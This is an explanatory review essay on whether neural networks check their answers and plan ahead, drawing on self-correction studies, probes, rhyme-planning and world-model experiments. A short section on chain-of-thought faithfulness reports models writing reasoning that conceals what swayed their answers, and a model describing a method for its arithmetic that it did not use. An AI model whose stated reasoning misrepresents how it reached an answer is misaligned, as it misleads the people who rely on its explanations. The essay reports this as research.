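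The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favoured safe play, which is sensible in most games because giving away a piece usually loses. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that such learned preferences, which they call safety priors, had overridden the solution.

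In these puzzles the last part of an internal trial is missing. The network contains a good candidate move and information about what follows from it, but its choice doesn't depend on them enough. It resembles the program that computes an accurate forecast and then acts by habit. A researcher who found the winning line in the middle layers and assumed the network would play it would have predicted the wrong move.

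An external search could have corrected many of these mistakes using the same network. Besides proposing moves, the network estimates the chance of winning from any position. Sandmann and colleagues gave it the positions after the winning move and after the move it had chosen. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher. A program that tried both moves on an internal board and compared these ratings would almost always have preferred the winning move.

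## Do reasoning models test their answers or only restate them?

Leela's network could have avoided many of its mistakes by rating the position that each move led to. A language model can take a similar second look by writing down an answer and then reading it. But when a model writes "let me check", it may be comparing its answer with the question or only restating it.

### Review without outside help

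Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its own answer without outside feedback, tools or any hint that the answer was wrong. They prompted the model three times, first to answer a question, then to review its answer and report any problems, and finally to answer the question again in light of the review.

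Earlier researchers had reported large gains from such prompts, but their programs compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with the key and then removed the key. The table shows the percentage of right answers on grade-school maths problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

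| Model and test | First answer | Review with the answer key | One review without the key | Two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. Its changes more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. The everyday questions have wrong options that sound relevant, so asking the model to look for problems could easily push it towards one of them. Two other wordings of the review prompt didn't help GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 either.

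Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a poor first prompt. In a writing task with constraints, the review prompt contained instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When they put all the instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any review, and the review lowered its score to 75.1.

### When does a review pay?

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the review spoils, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy after the review is then

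*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The review raises accuracy if (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *as*, where *a* is the share of answers that were right before the review, *r* is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and *s* is the share of right answers it spoils. This gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. A model that is right 95% of the time has to repair wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

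Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out that if *r* and *s* stay the same, accuracy approaches *r*/(*r* + *s*) over many rounds, wherever it started. Their predictions closely matched the accuracy of models such as Llama 3 8B over five rounds of review.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted repaired and spoiled answers for five newer models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gained a lot on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to make each variable true or false so that all of a formula's conditions hold. It gained nothing on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

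| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (*a*) | 75.6% | 35.0% |
| Wrong answers repaired (*r*) | 74% | 20% |
| Right answers spoiled (*s*) | 0% | 38% |
| Right after the review | 93.6% | 34.5% |
| Predicted limit after many reviews | 100% | 34% |

Accuracy on BBEH fell by only half a point, but the review changed more than a third of the right answers to wrong ones. With the same *r* and *s*, a model that started at 70% would fall to 49%, while one that started at 20% would rise to 28%.

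These counts can also help show whether the model tested its answers. If it had ignored its first answers and answered every question again with the same skill, as many answers would, on average, have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This is roughly what happened on BBEH, where the review corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong. On SAT, it corrected 17.9% and made none wrong, so the model must have done something better than answer again with the same skill. It may have checked its solutions, or it may have been more careful on the second attempt. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the review with a fresh attempt of equal length, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

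### What reinforcement learning changed

Developers have since trained models to review their work instead of only asking them to. One method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to improve its answer on a second attempt. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that SCoRe raised scores on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero with rewards for results that a program could verify, and the model began to evaluate its own reasoning within its chain of thought, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

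Reasoning models have also become better at finding mistakes. On a benchmark where a model must locate the first wrong step in a given chain of thought, the older GPT-4 scored between 17% and 62% on five tasks. Von Recum and colleagues report that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64% and 92%.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, gain from reviewing their own answers. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to maths problems. Another language model read every solution and marked each line that gave a candidate answer, whether right or wrong. People who inspected 426 of these marks agreed with 94% of them. A separate program then checked each candidate against the correct answer. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

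In over 90% of cases, the next candidate answer either repeated a wrong answer or was correct, as the previous one had been. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A perfect tester would also confirm most answers if most of them were right, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that reflection only restates answers. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected is more informative. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first detected answer and 84.7% when they let it continue. This means that, on balance, the extra text corrected about a fifth of the wrong first answers. That is a real benefit, but the models allocated their effort badly, producing more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones.

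Training on reflections mostly improved the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on six candidates scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Adding more examples of successful corrections to the training data didn't help, and the candidate after a wrong one was right only 4% to 6% of the time however many of these examples the data included.

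Reinforcement learning similarly raised the first-answer accuracy of two other models by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but increased their gains from later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with many reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

Some reflections contribute little to a model's answer. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models often seemed uncertain before a reflection that only affirmed earlier steps. Blocking the word "wait" whenever a model gave it a low probability shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

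### Planting an error

A model that rarely corrects itself may be unable to, or it may make few errors. Researchers can test which is true by planting an error. Silver and colleagues had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model change a detail, and then had the first model continue as if it had written everything itself. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B briefly continued with 1.5, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 and recalculated.

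The table shows the percentage of grade-school maths problems that six of the seven models solved.

| Model | No planted error | Error planted in its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4 | 89.3 |

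The small models mostly carried the error through to the end, while R1 recovered almost fully. QwQ's recovery depended on the style of the text. When another model had written the opening, QwQ solved only 24% of the problems, but R1 still solved 87%.

In the same month, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported much poorer recovery. The researchers tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to imitate R1's output. When they started the models' thinking with a complete but wrong solution from a weak model, accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised it to only about half its normal level at best.

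They also started the models' thinking with part of a solution to an unrelated question. They read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model then failed, and in 29 of them the model had questioned itself at least once. It had doubted details of the unrelated solution without noticing that it was solving the wrong problem. An expression of doubt is therefore weak evidence that a model is testing its whole approach.

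Von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text at various points in a model's own chain of thought. Most of the nine open models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, recovered almost fully. But the study used only problems that all the models had already solved, and the correct reasoning before the insertion was still there. The models in the study by Yang, Lee and colleagues had a much harder task, because they had to abandon a whole finished solution rather than find one bad step in a good one.

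The models' doubts did depend on what they were reading. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait", tried the step on an example and accepted it. When they inserted a false claim, it also wrote "Wait" but rejected the claim. In another test, they rewrote the chain of thought in a more assertive style without changing its content. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The low-probability doubts that Liu and colleagues blocked were mostly dispensable, but others apparently help. The rewriting changed more than the doubts, though, so this test can't show how much the doubts contributed.

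Reasoning models sometimes recover from an error without correcting it in their written reasoning. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often give a correct final answer even when a planted error has corrupted the reasoning they wrote. In those cases, the chain of thought doesn't show how the model recovered.

### People revise, models answer again

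Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and language models the same tasks and showed them an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. In one task, they chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a maths question. People who revised their own answers improved their accuracy from 83% to 88% on average, while the accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. In another task, they guessed a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. People's squared error fell by 18%, while every model's rose by 5% to 29%.

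Tao and colleagues also had the models answer every question a second time without seeing their first answer, a comparison that most earlier work lacked. They repeated both the revisions and the fresh attempts ten times. In the maths task, four of the five models did about as well when they answered afresh as when they revised, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when it revised. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models generate a new answer under the influence of the old one, whereas people correct particular errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception in a third task, about the order of events, where it scored 54.8% when it revised and 53.0% when it answered afresh. This gain was statistically significant, although the study's text says there were no such gains.

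In the maths task, the models were 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models detect their errors. But a model that just answers again would show the same pattern, because its answers to easy questions are right and stay the same, while its answers to hard questions vary and are often wrong.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong doesn't always help it find the right one. Tao and colleagues told five models which of their answers were wrong. With four options, a model that drops its first choice and guesses among the rest is right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer 41% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and the other two were right only 17% of the time, perhaps because they kept their first answer or preferred a particular wrong one. All five gained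 from the information partly because it told them which answers to keep.

The contrast with people is less clear-cut than the title suggests. The prompts presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which invites changes. A more neutral prompt in the film task made the models revise much less and reduced, but didn't remove, the harm. The people were a small group of paid annotators. Tao and colleagues report the comparison with fresh answers only for the models, so people may also have improved simply because they had a second try.

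Most of the models in these studies are now old or small. Tao and colleagues also tested two newer ones on the maths task, where a second pass lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. GPT-5.2 scored surprisingly far below the smaller model, possibly because it ran with little thinking time. In the study by Stav and colleagues, a second pass raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100% on SAT and from 84.0% to 85.1% on multiple-choice BBEH. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are strong models from late 2025, but companies have released stronger ones since. A strong reasoning model may gain little from a second pass because it has already checked its work in the first.

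### When is checking easier than solving?

A SAT formula with 30 variables has 2³⁰ possible solutions, about 1.1 billion, but to check a proposed one, a model only has to test whether it meets each condition. The question contains everything needed for the check, and a failed condition shows where the error is. In the pooled results for the five models, review removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT and changed very few right answers to wrong ones.

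This advantage depends on both the answer and the task. If a model claims that a formula has no solution, no single substitution can confirm it, and the checker may have to do as much work as the solver. Other tasks have nothing definite to check against. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily someone could verify the answers to each kind of question in BBEH. Models tended to gain more from review when answers were easier to verify. Film recommendation scored low, and models gained little or nothing on it.

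The word game Codenames also lacks a clear test. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others, and many clues are plausible. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. It responded to the request as if it were an instruction to change the clue. Other models improved, so review can be useful in this task.

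Checking can be harder than solving. When Yang, Lee and colleagues asked models whether a given solution was correct, the models recognised wrong solutions much less often than they solved the same problems from scratch. A checker has to follow someone else's reasoning and find the error, whereas a solver can use any method that works. However, the researchers told the models not to solve the problems themselves, which ruled out the most natural way to check.

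This also limits a broader claim by Tao and colleagues, who argue that a model can't become less uncertain about an answer by rereading it, because rereading adds no outside information. In a SAT puzzle, the question already determines whether a proposed solution is correct, but the model may not have worked this out yet. More computation can then reduce its uncertainty without new information.

### A tester with the same blind spots

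Suppose a shirt costs $20 after a 20% discount, and a model has to find the original price. It adds 20% to $20 and answers $24. Repeating the calculation gives $24 again, so the mistake goes undetected. Taking 20% off $24 gives $19.20 rather than $20, which shows that the answer is wrong, and the model can go on to find the right one, $25. This second check works because it doesn't assume that adding 20% reverses a 20% discount. But if the model had misread the price as $30, neither check would reveal the misreading, because both would use $30.

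A test by the same network is therefore least reliable where it is most needed, on errors that come from the network's own false beliefs. Say a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, 12 through slips and 8 through false beliefs. A review that repairs 90% of the slips and none of the other errors leaves about 9 wrong answers. After many reviews, 8 remain. The formula for repeated review would have predicted 100% accuracy, because it assumes that each round repairs the same share of the remaining errors. The first round here repaired 54%, but later rounds repair a smaller share because most of the remaining errors come from false beliefs.

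Using several copies of a model doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to maths problems. After nine answers in total, the group was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers.

A different model may make different mistakes, but a weaker one helps little. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 erred differently on about 30% of the questions in the maths task used by Tao and colleagues. Seeing the other model's answer before revising helped only the weaker of the two, and only in the first round. Von Recum and colleagues also swapped models after planting an error in a solution. A strong model with 32 billion parameters recovered in 97% to 99% of cases, whichever model had started the solution, while one with 1.5 billion recovered in about two thirds.

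Language models used as separate judges also tend to confirm the stated answer instead of checking the steps, according to 2026 findings cited in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* The paper describes a test in which researchers damage the reasoning but leave the correct final answer in place. A judge that rejects such a solution must have looked at the reasoning. Running code or asking an external checker avoids some of these problems, as long as the checker doesn't depend on the same mistaken belief.

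### Rejecting an approach midway

Besides rereading a finished answer, a model may start on an approach, work out that it leads to a contradiction, and drop it before reaching an answer. This is closer to an internal trial, because the model changes its choice after finding out where an approach leads. Kang and colleagues count all of this as part of the first answer, so their results provide little evidence about it. First answers improved after reinforcement learning, but this could be because the models got better at rejecting bad approaches or because their first ideas got better.

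One way to measure the effect is to stop a solution at various points, have the model finish it many times from each point, and count how often it succeeds. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) applies this to a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. In successful solutions, the chance of success typically rose in several steps. Corrections were sparse, but some changed the chance of success substantially, which would not be expected of sentences that only restated earlier work.

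Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which changed their approach in about 1% to 6% of solutions. When one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always chose its most probable next token, it was right in 20% of the solutions in which it changed its approach, 45 percentage points less than in the others. This doesn't show that changing its approach made it less accurate, because models are more likely to do so when a problem is hard or their first idea has failed.

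Comparing only solutions that have already gone wrong removes part of this problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that self-correction has little connection with success overall, but among solutions with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer. Some of that difference may arise because models correct the easier errors and miss the harder ones.

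The planted errors give firmer evidence because the researchers chose where to put them. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, the small models usually failed after someone altered their solution, so the error was enough to ruin the answer if left uncorrected. R1 still solved 89% of the problems, which means it usually rejected or bypassed the altered step before answering. However, these errors often contradicted the problem's wording, so a model may find them much easier to reject than a plausible approach of its own.

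## What happens inside a language model when it plans or checks?

A reasoning model's text doesn't always show how it recovered from an error, so researchers also examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

### Reading from the network whether an answer is right

A reasoning model's chain of thought often contains several intermediate answers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's hidden states contain information about which of these are correct. The researchers split each chain wherever the model wrote something like "wait" or "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the intermediate answer in each piece and compared it with the answer key. The researchers trained a small probe to estimate the probability that the answer was right from the hidden state at the end of the piece.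 They did this for six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using three sets of maths problems and one of logic puzzles.

One of the models was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned to imitate R1's output. Given a random pair of intermediate answers, one right and one wrong, its probe would rate the right one higher 82% of the time on grade-school maths, 84% on competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 67% on logic puzzles. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy is less informative here because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a probe could score well by labelling every answer right.

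The probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated at 80% were right. Across all models and tests, the average gap between the estimated probability and the share of right answers ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points.

The probe might partly be detecting easy problems instead of right answers. Its accuracy on MATH was already 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, before the model had written the answer, and peaked at 79%. A probe trained on grade-school maths scored only 56% on the logic puzzles, so it was not detecting a general sign of correctness.

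Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, controlled for difficulty by comparing different solutions to the same problem. They trained a network with about two million parameters to read a model's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step and score right solutions above wrong ones. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, it chose among eight solutions at least as well as a 55-million-parameter checker that read only the text. The hidden states therefore contain information about the particular solution. But a seven-billion-parameter checker that read the text did better on the harder tests, so the information may also be in the text.

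Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early on MATH. Without early stopping, the model's accuracy was 88.6%. When they accepted the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above 90%, accuracy stayed the same and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer and accuracy fell to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems in 500. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 80% at about the same output length.

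Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether their answers are right but don't make full use of this information. This model did keep writing after its hidden states indicated that its answer was probably right. It may still use the information in other ways, such as choosing between two answers. Training that rewards only right answers also wouldn't teach it to stop early. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to alter that information in the hidden states and see whether the network's output changes.

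### A check that researchers could switch off

In the number game CountDown, a player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 20, 14 and 40 can reach 28 with 40 × 14 / 20. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on this game. After training, the model listed combinations in a rigid format, writing "not 28" after each failure and "this works" after a success. The researchers therefore knew which token would show whether the model had classed a combination as correct.

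The check is unusually easy to locate because the model has to compare the number it has just calculated with a target at a known place in the question. In a transformer, attention heads move information from one token to another, so some heads probably attend to the target just before the model gives its verdict. If the model were judging a medical diagnosis, much of the relevant knowledge would be spread through its weights, and researchers wouldn't know where to look.

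Lee and colleagues found 33 attention heads, out of 576, that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had reached it. They also found weights in later layers that promote words such as "success" or "incorrect". They then tested the model with different components switched off, using 300 problems that it had originally solved and confirmed. Without the 33 heads, the model almost always failed to confirm a correct combination. Switching off three of them, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect. The model wrote "not 28" after a correct calculation and went on trying combinations indefinitely.

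Switching off the later weights that promote words for success made the model less certain, but it usually still accepted the correct combination. Switching off the three heads made most of these weights nearly inactive. This suggests that the heads bring in the information for the comparison and the later weights help turn the result into words.

This comes close to a complete internal trial, because the model writes down a candidate, calculates its result, compares the result with the target, and stops or continues accordingly. However, switching off the heads may just cut the network off from the target, without which it can't confirm anything. A more specific intervention would make the heads pass on 34 instead of 28 and test whether the model then accepts 40 + 14 − 20.

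Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, after showing it five worked examples in the same format. This time they switched off 351 of its 1,920 heads, and the effect was mostly temporary. The model first rejected a correct combination, then wrote "Wait", checked it again and accepted it, so it apparently has more than one way to check a result. But it was playing the same game, with the target stated in the question, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it checks answers when it isn't told what the result should be.

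### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model may also select part of its output long before writing it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

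The researchers traced the model's internal activity with a substitute network that is easier to read. It breaks the activity down into features, which are patterns that often stand for a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. The comparison with a starving animal disappeared, and hunger became "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. These changes had an effect only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green"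 made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases.

These results are stronger evidence of planning than a probe could give, because the change affected the whole line and not just its last word. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also warn that their case studies are a biased sample, since their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

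The rhyme experiment shows only part of an internal trial. The network represented "rabbit" and "habit" at once as possible endings, and it built the line toward "rabbit". But the experiment doesn't show that the network predicted how a line ending in "habit" would turn out, or that it chose "rabbit" because of such a prediction.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). They don't accept a successful probe as sufficient evidence of planning, since a probe could also predict the next numbers of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even if the model had not planned them.

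The researchers first tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant", so it has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The models chose "an" less often when the researchers silenced features for the planned word, and more often when they strengthened those features in failed cases, so this is planning, though only one word ahead.

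Rhyming couplets gave less evidence of planning. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened features for the original rhyme and strengthened features for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test whether the model had chosen the earlier words in the line to lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the old and the new second lines. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, whereas the new line should have made that rhyme more likely if the model had planned for it. Only a small minority of couplets showed signs of shorter plans, for phrases such as "in the night".

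In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call this kind of planning a universal mechanism. Adding a pattern of activity at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. In one model, for example, a line about soaring where "true joy will sing" became one about soaring "bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. But the subject of the poem may explain some of this, because a couplet that opens with a bird's wing will probably stay with birds, which makes "sing" a likely ending even without a plan.

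Where researchers intervene also matters. Maar and colleagues changed the activity either at the line break or at the last word of the first line, whichever had the larger effect. A change at that last word would also affect a model that plans nothing and only looks back at the word when it produces the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could read information about the coming rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, while the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, hardly changed. Replacing the hidden state at the rhyme word did redirect the other large models, so those models evidently took the rhyme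 from that word. The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%, but the contrast with the other models is large.

Several models therefore had the rhyme available at the line break but didn't use it there. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that they planned as Gemma did. These results don't fit a simple rule that larger models plan, and they don't show how newer models trained with reinforcement learning write poems. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training might encourage planning, because the model has to continue from its own earlier words, even when they were poor choices. In ordinary training on text, the model receives the correct next word even after a wrong guess.

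### Is there a world model to test against?

Writing towards a chosen word takes little knowledge of the world, but rejecting an action because of its consequences requires reasonably accurate information about them. Language models do combine some facts internally. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer, but the replacement shows that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

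Board games let researchers look for a more complete world model. In Othello, players flip their opponent's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. Ma and Rui mention two studies of transformers trained on this game. Li and colleagues found in 2022 that such a network develops a representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a linear probe can read this representation and that researchers can intervene on it. The network therefore represents more than common move sequences, but it may not represent every position consistently.

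Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) designed tests for this kind of consistency in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They start from the observation that a model can predict legal next moves without knowing where it is. If a robot can turn left at every junction in a building, a model that always proposes "left" never makes an illegal move, but it has no map. The tests therefore compare whole sequences of moves:

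- If two sequences lead to the same place, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- If two sequences lead to different places, the model should recognise continuations that are possible from one and not from the other.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the workshop by the ramp or the corridor. If a model includes the back door as a way out only when the robot came by the ramp, it represents one room as two. A model can also merge separate places, for example by giving the workshop and the yard the same onward routes. Either mistake can go unnoticed as long as the robot makes its usual trips.

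Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a route to the destination. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced occasional detours, networks trained on efficient routes failed much more often, while a network trained on random routes did better. Similarly, large language models could solve many logic puzzles about seating but often treated equivalent descriptions differently.

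A planner that tested its options against the taxi network's map could compare familiar routes fairly well, but on a detour it might reject a good street or choose one that doesn't exist. As with MuZero's model, accurate prediction on ordinary examples is poor evidence that a model can evaluate an unusual action.

### Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

Language models can also write out the consequences of an option, but the text may not reflect how they reach their answers. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that one internal pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation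 after the answer, so it could not have influenced the answer as a chain of thought can.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a famous professor favours option C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is present, and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues regard this as another form of planning, because the model must already represent the suggested answer when it writes the reasoning that leads there.

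Another way is to change a written step, as in the experiments with planted errors, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the text influenced the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have detected and rejected the bad step, or its answer may never have depended on the written steps.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the difference in small transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic where numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 counts as 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, the network should write the intermediate step 18 − 19 and then the answer 96. If a researcher changes the 18 in the written step to 50, the new answer shows what the network relies on.

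| How the network reasons | What its answer depends on | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | the written step | 50 − 19 = 31 |
| Skipping the step | the original question | 96 |
| Mixed | whether the two agree | no clear favourite |

Before the change, any of these kinds of network could write the same correct step and answer. Checking that the reasoning is consistent therefore can't show whether the answer depended on that reasoning.

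Wang and colleagues put errors into the questions and written steps of the training examples and found that the networks came to rely on whichever was more trustworthy. When 10% of the questions and 1% of the steps contained errors, the network reasoned step by step. When both error rates were 10%, it ended up in the mixed mode. With errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps, it reasoned step by step early in training, then passed through the mixed mode, and finally learned to answer without using its written reasoning.

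In the mixed mode, the network's internal activity differed between steps that matched the question and steps that didn't. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. It is a simple form of checking, since the network becomes uncertain when a step doesn't match but doesn't correct the step.

Harder questions made the networks more faithful. When Wang and colleagues added another operation to the question, the networks kept relying on the written step at higher error rates. The extra operation made it harder to calculate the answer directly, while using the written step still took only one operation. These are tiny networks trained without reinforcement learning, so the error rates at which they switched can't be applied to commercial models. But the same reasoning suggests that researchers could make experiments with planted errors more informative by using problems that a model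 can't solve without writing. If the model still recovers from the errors on those problems, it can't have worked out the answer internally and ignored the text.

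## Can an agent make its dangerous mistakes only in imagination?

A language model can write down a wrong step and reject it without harming anyone, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake in the world to find out that it is one. Safe exploration is the problem of learning what is dangerous without causing harm. A world model could let the robot fall only in imagination, once the model has learned what a fall is and where it would happen.

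### A limit on average harm

The usual approach scores harm separately from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It then has to

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) while keeping *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward of policy π, *J*꜀ is its expected total cost, and *d* is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. With a single score, an agent can pay for harm with good work. The delivery robot lost 50 points for a fall, so seven dry trips by the ramp at 8 points each would make up for it. With a separate limit, extra deliveries can't make up for falls.

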